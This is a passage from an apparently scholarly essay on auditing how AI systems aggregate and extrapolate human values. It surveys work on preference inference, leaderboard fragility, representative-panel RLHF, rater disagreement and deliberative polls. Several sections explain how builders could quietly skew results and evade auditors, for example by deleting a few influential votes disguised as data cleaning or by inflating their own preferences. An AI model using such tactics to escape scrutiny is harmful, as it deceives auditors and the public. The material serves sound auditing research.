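The extra weight η_i is never negative, and is zero for anyone whose welfare is above their minimum.

Suppose model A is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Bob, model B is worth 0 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and model C is worth 6 to Ann and 3 to Bob. With equal weights, A wins. If the designers guarantee Bob at least 3, C wins. But C would also win without any guarantee if they gave Bob one and a half times Ann's weight. An outsider who sees them choose C can't tell whether they guaranteed Bob a minimum or gave him more weight.

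More answers from the same model won't show which explanation is right. The guarantee covers Bob's average welfare over all the questions the model will face, so his extra weight affects every answer, including those on questions where he was in no danger. The only exceptions are questions where the adjusted weights produce an exact tie. To find out, the auditor would have to see the designers rebuild the model for a different mix of questions. If Bob did well enough on the new mix without help, a guarantee would add no weight, but a permanent bonus would remain.

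The proof assumes that a model can mix behaviours, for example by giving one answer 30% of the time and another 70%. If a system must pick a single option instead, its outputs may show more clearly whether it uses a guarantee, because a guarantee can make it choose a compromise that no set of weights would select, such as the earlier option worth 5 to each person.

### What pooled answers conceal

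Developers often train a language model on people's choices between responses without recording who made each choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting model's effect on everyone's welfare depends on these annotators only through the share who chose each response to each question. The proof assumes that:

- a weighted sum of fixed features of a response can represent each person's values;
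- training has reached a point where small changes no longer improve the fit;
- the mix of questions in training matches the mix in use.

Suppose 60% of a model's training answers to a question favour one response. The developers may have asked 60 supporters and 40 opponents and counted them equally, or asked 40 supporters and 60 opponents and used each supporter's answer 2.25 times as often as each opponent's. Both procedures train the same model, so its outputs can't show whom the developers asked or how they weighted the answers.

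The developers have even more freedom if they can vary the annotators' weights from question to question. On each question, they can move the model's answer anywhere between those of the two most extreme annotators, provided that one model can represent all the answers. The model would still fit the reweighted data perfectly, so a good fit isn't evidence of fair sampling. If the developers have to count everyone equally on every question, at most one model fits perfectly. An auditor with records of who gave each answer could check whether everyone was counted equally.

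Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and guarantees "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They add that developers already make such a choice in ordinary training when they choose the annotators.

They also compared several rules on real preferences. Their largest set of language-model data came from Community Alignment, a collection of choices between chatbot responses by people in five countries. The researchers estimated the values of 2,387 annotators on 15 features and calculated how each person would fare under four kinds of rule:

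| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximize total welfare | Some people do worse than with random answers |
| Train on pooled answers | Some people do worse than with random answers |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | Some people do worse than with random answers |
| Maximize total welfare with a guaranteed minimum | Nobody falls below the minimum, but average welfare is lower |

Average welfare fell further as the guaranteed minimum rose. Most of the loss came from a few people whose guarantees forced the model away from what everyone else wanted. In the terms of the proof, these people had extra weight. An auditor who inferred weights from the model's answers would find a few unusually influential people, but would need other evidence to learn that the model would otherwise have harmed them.

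The estimates for individuals are rough. The fitted values predicted about 75% of the choices that the researchers held back for testing. When they repeated the analysis with a more flexible model of people's values, their new estimates of how each person's participation affected each other person correlated at only 0.47 with the originals. They attribute this mainly to noisy measurement. The finding that some people lose under the first three rules is therefore more reliable than any claim about who loses because of whom.

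### Separating values from mistakes

Extrapolation distance is harder to recover, because nobody can observe extrapolated values directly. A system has to infer them from what people say and do, after deciding which of their choices were mistakes.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including any biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, not the reward function or the planner that produced it.

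"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the wants and produces the behaviour observed. The result holds even if the observer can predict what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't help.

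Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the wants and the planner together. By this measure, reversing everything a person wants adds almost no complexity, because the program needs only a short extra instruction telling the planner to pursue the opposite of its goals. The simplest explanations of all include some absurd ones, such as that a person wants nothing, or that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. (These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character.)

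In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A, wrongly believing that it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. His request is consistent with three explanations, each of which leads to a different extrapolation. If he wants the diamond, a system that extrapolated his wishes would give him box B. If he simply wants whatever he asks for, it would give him box A. If he dreads diamonds and reliably acts against his own interests, it would keep box B away from him.

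Fred's behaviour doesn't rule out the third explanation, but nobody would take it seriously because people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They work well for diamonds and less well elsewhere. In research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

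Two teams of builders could have the same complete record of human behaviour and extrapolate different values from it because they made different assumptions about people's mistakes. No further observation of those people would show which team was right. An auditor who had the extrapolated values could measure how far they were from people's present values, but couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether the system had corrected people's errors or replaced their goals. The builders would have to publish their assumptions about mistakes so that auditors could vary them like any other setting.

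The same problem arises when an auditor studies the system itself. An auditor who knows neither the input values nor the formula cannot infer the values from the decisions, because any set of values fits any set of decisions under some formula.

Armstrong and Mindermann still think a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. Pardeshi and colleagues made progress by assuming a power mean, and Björkegren and colleagues by assuming a particular relationship between consumption and welfare. Auditors will need similar assumptions and should report how much their conclusions depend on them.

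### Telling similar settings apart

If the auditor knows people's values, a well-chosen question can distinguish settings that give the same result on another question. In the worked example with options X and Y, any of three changes moves the sum from −0.16 to −0.01: leaving out half the large group, extrapolating that group further, or counting the builders two and a half times. Y wins in all these cases, and even an auditor who saw the sum couldn't tell which change the builders had made.

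Suppose the system also decides two more questions between an option X and an option Y, with the same threshold of +0.05. On the second question, the large group's net preference for X is −0.3 and would not change with more reflection, while everyone else's is the same as before. On the third, the builders have no preference, the large group's net preference is −0.1 however much it reflects, and everyone else's is +0.2.

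| | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | Y (−0.16) | Y (−0.01) | Y (+0.03) |
| Half the large group left out | Y (−0.01) | X (+0.065) | X (+0.055) |
| Further extrapolation | Y (−0.01) | Y (−0.01) | Y (+0.03) |
| Builders count 2.5 times | Y (−0.01) | X (+0.14) | Y (+0.03) |

The second question separates further extrapolation from the omission, because reflection no longer affects the sum but missing people still do. The third separates the omission from the builders' extra weight, because extra weight has no effect when the builders don't care. Y wins all three questions under both further extrapolation and the original setting, so the auditor needs the sum on the first question to tell them apart.

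An auditor still cannot tell some settings apart. Leaving out half the large group has the same effect as halving the weight of all its members, unless the people left out disagree with those who remain. If the builders excluded members below a minimum age, then to distinguish this from a lower weight the auditor would need a question on which younger and older members had different views.

The auditor also has to know which views would change with reflection. Opinion polls can't show this, because they measure present values. Suppose a system's decisions keep departing from public opinion in the direction the builders favour. One explanation is that the builders gave their own values extra weight. Another, which the builders may offer, is that everyone would come to agree with them after enough thought. An outsider can't rule out either explanation without the extrapolated values.

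### What each level of access reveals

The following table is an inference from these results, and nobody has tested it on a working system. "Many outputs" means that the auditor has many decisions but no data on the values behind them. "Power to rerun" means that the auditor also has those values and can change the settings and the inputs.

| Lever | One output | Many outputs | Outputs plus each person's extrapolated values | Power to rerun |
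|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Silent | Silent | Signature, if the data cover excluded people and their views differ | Signature |
| Weighting | Silent | Silent | Signature for a few groups, but weight and scale remain mixed | Signature |
| Extrapolation distance | Silent | Silent | Shows the gap from present values, but not whether it corrects mistakes | Shows the effect on the result, but not the right distance |
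| Default | Silent, unless the system reports using it | Partial signature, if one option keeps winning when people disagree | Signature in near-ties, but unused defaults stay silent | Signature, if the auditor creates the conflict that triggers it |

Seeing the extrapolated values helps an auditor most in recovering the inclusion and weighting settings, but only if the values are genuine. Builders could hide extra weight for themselves by exaggerating their own preferences in the data they hand over, and the auditor would then find equal weights. To prevent this, each person would need a way to inspect and dispute their own entry, which would be difficult if the entry described what they would want after reflection they haven't done.

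Defaults cause a different problem, because a system may use them only in emergencies. A million routine decisions may not show what it does when an extrapolation is unreadable or the contributors vote no. Even when the system does use a default, its outputs may not identify which one. In the earlier bargaining example, a 70–30 division could mean either that the first person would get 40 without a deal or that the second would lose 40. Reducing the total to 30 units would distinguish these cases, because the first person would reject any deal in the first case but accept one in the second.

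### The cost of looking

More access makes detection easier, but it also shows people results they may want to change. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a system to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes. If they looked at its plans first, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and override it. But if they refused on principle to look, they could miss a program error that turns their world into paperclips.

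Looking at the result could also destroy the agreement that made the project possible. An example on Arbital is two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree to let an AI work it out by sound methods. They can accept this more easily before they know the answer. People who disagree about values could similarly accept a procedure in advance, but the losing side would have a reason to attack the procedure once they saw the result.

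Under Arbital's proposed compromise, one person inspects the output and can only let it proceed or stop it, so the programmers don't learn why that person rejected it. In one version, the inspector sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". This would discourage a veto based on distaste, but might also discourage a justified one.

A single yes-or-no verdict can prevent a disaster, but it reveals little about which settings the builders chose. It carries at most one bit, while identifying one of the 81 combinations of settings discussed earlier takes about 6.3 bits. Repeated vetoes would reveal more, but they would also bring back the problem of gerrymandering.

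Auditors could avoid some of this conflict by testing the system on invented people. They would write the values themselves, so they would know the inputs that Pardeshi and colleagues' method requires, and could include as many close contests and deadlocks as they wanted. The system's answers would reveal its weights and defaults but not what it would decide for humanity, so the builders would have little reason to override those answers. Auditors couldn't use these tests to check whether the system extrapolates real people well or whether the final list of participants leaves anyone out. They would also need proof that the builders would use the same software and settings for the real run.

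## Experiments with recorded human preferences and trained language models

Nobody has built a system that combines humanity's extrapolated values, but AI developers already combine the preferences of thousands of people when they rank language models by public vote or train them on human feedback. Researchers have rerun some of these procedures with one setting changed and compared the results. These experiments all use preferences that people had already expressed or ratings that a researcher invented, so none tests extrapolated values (d is always 0 in the earlier notation).

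### Dropping two votes

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, introduced earlier, to turn the votes into a score for each language model, and ranks the language models by score.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

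Testing every possible pair of votes would mean recalculating the ranking about 1.65 billion times, and larger sets would take far longer. The researchers used a shortcut:

1. Calculate scores from all the votes, then pick the leader and the rival closest to it.
2. Estimate how much the gap between their scores would change if each vote disappeared. Calculus gives this estimate without a new calculation of the scores.
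3. Delete the votes that help the leader most, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Recalculate the scores exactly and see whether the rival now leads. If it doesn't, try the next rival.

This takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. Step 4 recalculates exactly, so every reported change of leader is real. But the estimates in step 2 can miss an influential combination of votes, so a ranking that passes may still be fragile.

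A vote's influence depends partly on how surprising it is. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up in proportion to 0.05, while a loss pulls it down in proportion to 0.95. Both deleted votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. GPT-5.1, a newer model, judged both votes atypical of users' preferences.

The researchers ran the same search on other rankings of AI models and on two sports:

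| Dataset | Who judged | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
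| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Only the last three rankings kept their leader when the search could delete up to 1% of the data. This is a weak test for tennis, because 1% of 278 matches allows only two deletions. The researchers think MT-bench's stability is probably due to its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its leader may have fewer close rivals.

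Random deletions had much less effect. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. Testing with random deletions is therefore a poor way to estimate what someone could achieve by choosing which votes to delete.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also tried reversing votes. They found that reversing three votes or deleting five changed the leader on the same Chatbot Arena data. Huang and colleagues had needed only two deletions, so neither method can be relied on to find the smallest number. For WebDev Arena the two teams reported 18 and 179 deletions, but both reported 92 for the expert version of MT-bench.

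Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which counted a change in ranking only if the two models' margins of error no longer overlapped. Changing a ranking then took about 13 times as many alterations on average, but several rankings still changed when the search could alter up to 5% of the data.

Few people would defend a rule that deletes two particular votes, but builders who knew which votes mattered could again present the deletion as data cleaning, for example by discarding every vote in which a top model loses to a very weak one. Which version of GPT-4 ranks first matters little, but in a value-aggregation system, two options with almost equal support could affect people's lives very differently.

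The final ranking alone would not reveal the deletion, because either version of GPT-4 is a plausible leader. Anyone with the full set of votes could find the influential ones in minutes, unless the site had removed them before releasing the data.

Builders can also exclude people by a shared trait, which is easier to defend. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 newer votes from the same site, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and calculated a separate ranking for each language family. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and one of them, Grok-4, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

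Some of this movement is probably noise. Fifty-two models form 1,326 pairs, so a small language family may have few or no votes for many pairs. The released data also don't identify voters, so an outsider can recount the votes by language but can't check whether one person voted many times.

### Training on a representative panel

Developers also train models on people's preferences, often collected from whoever volunteered. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a more representative group would produce a different model. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do, and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

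Their data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,394 people rated the answers of language models and gave details about themselves. The researchers set quotas to match the US adult population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then used an algorithm to design a lottery over panels of 145 people that met the quotas. The algorithm makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

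They used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' preferences. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone's preferences but weighted each person's by their chance of selection. Suppose a pool contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of 20 must have ten of each. Each graduate has a 1 in 8 chance of selection and each non-graduate a 1 in 2 chance, so the soft panel gives each non-graduate four times as much weight as each graduate.

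The two methods pursue the same target on average. Let k be the size of the panel, π_i person i's chance of selection, and L_i how badly the model fits that person's preferences. Then

average over all panels of (1/k) × (sum of L_i over panel members) = (1/k) × (sum of π_i × L_i over everyone).

The left side is what hard-panel training would minimize on average over many draws, and the right side is what soft-panel training minimizes.

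The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, for the same number of steps. To compare them, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in a separate project. They generated 40 questions for each principle and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers five times per question, which produced 15,000 rankings. The last column gives each model's average Borda score, which runs from 0 (always last) to 4 (always first):

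| Model | People | Comparisons | How the training counts them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | Each panel member equally | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | Everyone PRISM had marked as part of a representative US sample | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | Each person by chance of selection | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | Each comparison equally | 1.93 |
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | No feedback | 1.49 |

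The order was the same under six scoring rules: Borda, Copeland, Kemeny–Young, Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Mallows. Copeland, for example, subtracts each model's losses in pairwise comparisons from its wins, while Kemeny–Young gives the order that conflicts least with the individual rankings. The order was also the same for two smaller Llama models. By contrast, the 23 ballots discussed earlier gave different winners under different rules.

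This agreement covers only the rules for scoring the finished models. The researchers didn't vary the rule that combined people's preferences during training. All six scores also rely on the same AI judge, so they would share any bias it has.

The benefit of representativeness itself is harder to measure. The hard panel did much better than the soft panel, although both have the same target on average, so something other than representativeness must have helped. The fixed number of training steps meant about 20 passes through the hard panel's comparisons but only two through the full pool's. The researchers retrained the hard-panel and US-subset models for fewer steps, so that each changed about as much as the full-pool model, and the models still ranked in the same order. The researchers also drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw, and they would have to draw more to rule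 that out.

The comparison between the soft panel and the full pool also changes two settings at once. In the full pool, people who supplied more comparisons have more influence. The soft panel removes this advantage and also adjusts for demographic traits. The quotas describe the United States, but only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from there.

Someone who saw only the final model would have little chance of noticing the soft panel's weights. The judge preferred the soft-panel model's answers to the full-pool model's in 52.0% of comparisons, and an outsider with both models would need about 4,900 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The hard-panel model won 61.8% of its comparisons with the full-pool model, so about 140 would be enough. In either case the outsider would need the full-pool model, which the builders had decided not to release, and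 the difference alone wouldn't reveal who was on the panel.

### Whose ratings count, and what happens when raters disagree

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of choosing different raters with the effect of technical choices that get less attention. They presented the study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five AI responses to prompts about gender. Raters used a five-point scale to score toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

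The researchers trained seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. In one experiment, they prepared the same toxicity ratings in five ways:

| Treatment of disagreement | What the model learns from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every individual rating | −0.242 |
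| Average | The mean rating, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Each change is relative to the same model without this training. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 1.5 times as much as majority vote did and about six times as much as full consensus did.

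Part of the difference comes from the amount of data. Full consensus discards about 85% of the 1,761 responses and leaves roughly 260, so its weak result may be due more to the small dataset than to consensus itself. Dataset size can't easily explain why averaging beat majority vote, since both produce one rating per response. With about three raters for each response and five possible ratings, many responses would have no single most common rating. Random tie-breaking would then make majority vote resemble random selection, and the results of the two methods are close.

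In another experiment, the researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher on that measure than those trained on Black raters'.

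It would be misleading to compare these group effects directly with the 0.242 reduction, which measures the distance from a model without the training. A fairer comparison uses the difference between two settings of the same choice. Only the comparison of women and men measured toxicity as its main outcome:

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating or full consensus | 0.203 |
| DPO or GRPO as the training method | 0.139 |
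| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the average for that set. In this study, the choice between DPO and GRPO made about four times as much difference as the choice between women's and men's ratings. Builders could therefore balance their raters carefully and still change the model more through choices that look purely technical. The study covered only a few groups of raters and one topic, so it doesn't show that the choice of group matters less in general.

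Lower toxicity also doesn't establish better representation. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives made the models safer, but they didn't ask the raters whether the finished models reflected their views. This omission matters for the results on emotional awareness. Conservative and Black raters were more likely than liberal and White raters to call a response emotionally aware, yet GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, gave lower scores to the models trained on their ratings. Those groups may have supplied a weaker training signal because they were easier to please, or the judge may have had standards closer to those of the other groups. Two human experts checked the judge on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time, but that check is too small to settle which explanation is right.

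Someone who saw only a final model couldn't tell from its toxicity which setting the builders had used. Majority vote reduced toxicity by 0.158. Keeping every rating, which handles disagreement in the opposite way, reduced it by 0.159 when the model was also trained for emotional awareness. An outsider without the original model couldn't calculate these reductions.

### Leaving the rule to the model

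Builders can also leave the choice of rule to a language model, perhaps without noticing that there is a choice. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, published in August, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on problems in which two people must agree on one of five options. One of the cases was:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
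| Second person's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but D is best for whoever ends up less satisfied. Du calls the rule that picks C "additive utilitarian" and the rule that picks D "least misery". These rules correspond to the average and the minimum, the two ends of the family of power means described earlier.

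Du prepared 600 conflicts of this kind with random ratings from 0 to 10, and 600 more with real film ratings from the website MovieLens. Each model saw every case under three sets of instructions:

- **Unspecified:** the user asked for a joint recommendation and said nothing about how to combine the ratings.
- **Retained:** the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask first if reasonable methods could give different answers.
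- **Delegated:** the user told the model to choose a reasonable method, make a recommendation and briefly explain its approach.

When users retained the choice, GPT recommended an option once in 1,200 cases and the other models never did. The models nearly always explained which method led to which option and asked the user to choose. When both people had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, so they hadn't simply become unhelpful. When the user said nothing about the rule, the models made a recommendation in 93% to 98% of the conflicts, and when the user delegated the choice, they always did.

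The models followed different implicit rules. The table gives the share of recommendations that matched the highest total. Nearly all the others matched the highest minimum:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, unspecified | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, unspecified | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
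| Film ratings, delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Du also told each model which rule to use on 250 of the conflicts, once for each rule. All 1,500 answers were correct, so the differences don't come from poor arithmetic.

None of the models seems to have a fixed rule of its own. GPT almost always maximized the total with random ratings, but did so only slightly more than half the time with film ratings. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Delegation moved Claude and Qwen towards the highest total but moved GPT away from it on the random ratings. Some of these shifts may be due to the request for an explanation, which only the delegated instructions included.

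These were small problems with two people and explicit numbers, and a system combining billions of people's values would probably not ask a chatbot to pick the winner. But builders might use language models for smaller steps, such as reconciling conflicting statements from one person. If the instruction were only to "combine these preferences reasonably", the method would depend on the model, and switching to another supplier's model could change the method even if the written rules stayed the same. With the film ratings and delegated instructions, switching from Claude to Qwen would raise the share of choices that maximize the total from 40.5% to 86.0%.

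A single recommendation wouldn't reveal the rule, because both C and D are reasonable answers. Someone who could question the final model would have a better chance of finding the rule if they wrote conflicts like Du's, ran each one several times and measured how often the model favours the total or the minimum. They would need to use the builders' instructions and the same kind of data, since both affected the results. Asking the model to explain its recommendations may not be enough, because Du cites earlier work in which language models' explanations didn't clearly match the rules their recommendations resembled.

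## Surveys and deliberation studies on how far opinions move with information

Nobody can yet compute what people would want after ideal reflection, and behaviour alone can't show whether a system has worked it out correctly. The nearest evidence on extrapolation distance comes from surveys that compare well-informed people with everyone else, experiments that give people information and time to discuss it, and computer simulations of both. All of it covers short distances, usually a few days of thought at most, so it can show how opinions start to move but not where they would end up.

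### Simulating an informed electorate

Political scientists estimate what voters would think if they knew more by looking at knowledgeable people who otherwise resemble them:

1. Give each survey respondent a knowledge score K between 0 and 1, using a quiz or an interviewer's rating.
2. Record each person's opinion and their traits D, such as age, sex, income and education.
3. Fit a formula that predicts opinions from knowledge and traits. For a yes-or-no question, a common choice is

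   probability of yes = Φ(a + bK + cD + eKD)

   where Φ converts any number into a probability and the data determine a, b, c and e.
4. Leave everyone's traits alone, set K to 1, and recalculate each person's probability.
5. Average the new probabilities and compare the result with actual opinion.

The last term, eKD, allows knowledge to move different groups' opinions in opposite directions. For example, learning how a tax works might lead rich people to oppose it and poor people to support it.

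The political scientist Larry Bartels applied a version of this method to six American presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992, in *Uninformed votes* (1996). One of the two hopes he tested was that ignorant voters use shortcuts to vote as they would if they knew more. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels discusses a famous example of such a shortcut. President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk, and the political scientist Samuel Popkin thought this gave Mexican American voters an easy test of whether Ford understood them. Bartels replies that nobody knows whether Ford would have been less sensitive to their concerns than Ronald Reagan, his rival for the nomination.

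Individual voters' mistakes only partly cancelled out across the electorate. The average voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from its estimated value if the voter were fully informed. In the overall vote, Democrats did almost two points better than they would have with informed voters, and sitting presidents did almost five points better. Losing five points would turn a 52–48 win into a 47–53 defeat.

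Similar calculations for policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 national election surveys don't consistently favour one political side. Because knowledge is low on average and unevenly spread across social groups, the public can look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if it were informed.

Two features of the method limit what an auditor can learn from it. A score of K = 1 means only that someone knows as much as the best-informed respondents, who are far from ideal reflection. For any one kind of person, the output of the formula above can only keep rising or keep falling as K increases, so it can't show a case where a little knowledge pushes people one way and a lot pushes them back.

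The main objection is that knowledge may stand in for something else. People who follow politics differ from those who don't, and the surveys measure only some of the differences. Which traits the analyst includes can decide the result. Suppose 100 people have these views on an option X:

| Group | People | Support for X |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates with little knowledge | 56 | 35% |
| Non-graduates with much knowledge | 14 | 40% |
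| Graduates with little knowledge | 6 | 65% |
| Graduates with much knowledge | 24 | 70% |

At present, 46% support X. If the analyst compares graduates with graduates and non-graduates with non-graduates, informed support is 49%, and X still loses. If the analyst leaves education out of the model, it predicts that everyone, once informed, would think like the average knowledgeable person. Most knowledgeable people here are graduates, so informed support rises to 59%.

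Both choices are defensible. Holding education fixed avoids mistaking a graduate's interests for knowledge, while leaving it out makes sense because education is one way people become informed. But the builders of an advanced AI would probably be highly educated, and leaving education out would usually move the result towards people like them. Even the 49% could be too high, because if curious people both learn more and like X more, teaching facts to everyone else might not change their minds at all.

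### Paying people to find out

Another approach is to give people a reason to learn before asking what they think. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, analyse a process in which people first predict the margin of a vote and then vote. The organizers pay generously for accurate predictions, whichever way someone votes.

The payment helps because ignorance costs a bettor money. If most voters share a misconception that an hour's reading would correct, a bettor who suspects this can predict the margin better by doing the reading. With large enough prizes, people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated and so cancel out in a large group.

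Camara and colleagues prove that this approach can recover the average value that informed people would place on an option, provided people settle on a favourable pattern of behaviour. If the pattern is unfavourable, the estimate is still no worse than one based only on people's initial beliefs. They also prove that no method can give the same guarantee for some other statistics, such as how many people would buy a product at a given price. A system that adds up strength of preference may therefore be easier to check against informed opinion than one that counts how many people pass a threshold of support.

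The proofs assume that each person can discover their own informed value at some finite cost. This is reasonable for a new product or a tax proposal, but it fails for the longer distances Yudkowsky describes, since no prize would let someone find out what they'd want after growing into a person they can't yet understand.

### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls directly measure how information and discussion affect opinions. Organizers survey a representative sample, give them balanced briefings and time to argue, and survey them again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the result as a hypothetical public will, because it reflects what people would think under better conditions and covers only a fixed list of options.

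One of the best-documented deliberation studies is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Participants read the strongest arguments for and against 47 proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but had no briefings or organized discussions, and their views hardly changed.

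The researchers concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. Some of the average ratings moved a long way:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
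| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

On 9 of the 26 proposals, one party's average crossed the midpoint to the other party's side. Support for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats. A system that extrapolated these voters' views by one weekend would therefore decide some issues differently from one that used their present views.

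The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, though not on the Green New Deal. This supports the hope, central to CEV, that people's wishes converge as they learn more and think together. But the researchers had selected these proposals because the parties were far apart on them, which left plenty of room for convergence. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals. More information seems to narrow large partisan gaps more reliably than it produces agreement in general.

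Participants with the most extreme views, who had answered 0 or 10, moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Part of this is arithmetic, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down. But the effect remained on every proposal after the researchers compared it with changes in the control group.

In a follow-up, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and surveyed the participants again ten months later. A negative change is a move to the left:

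| Issue | Change over the weekend | Change remaining ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 |

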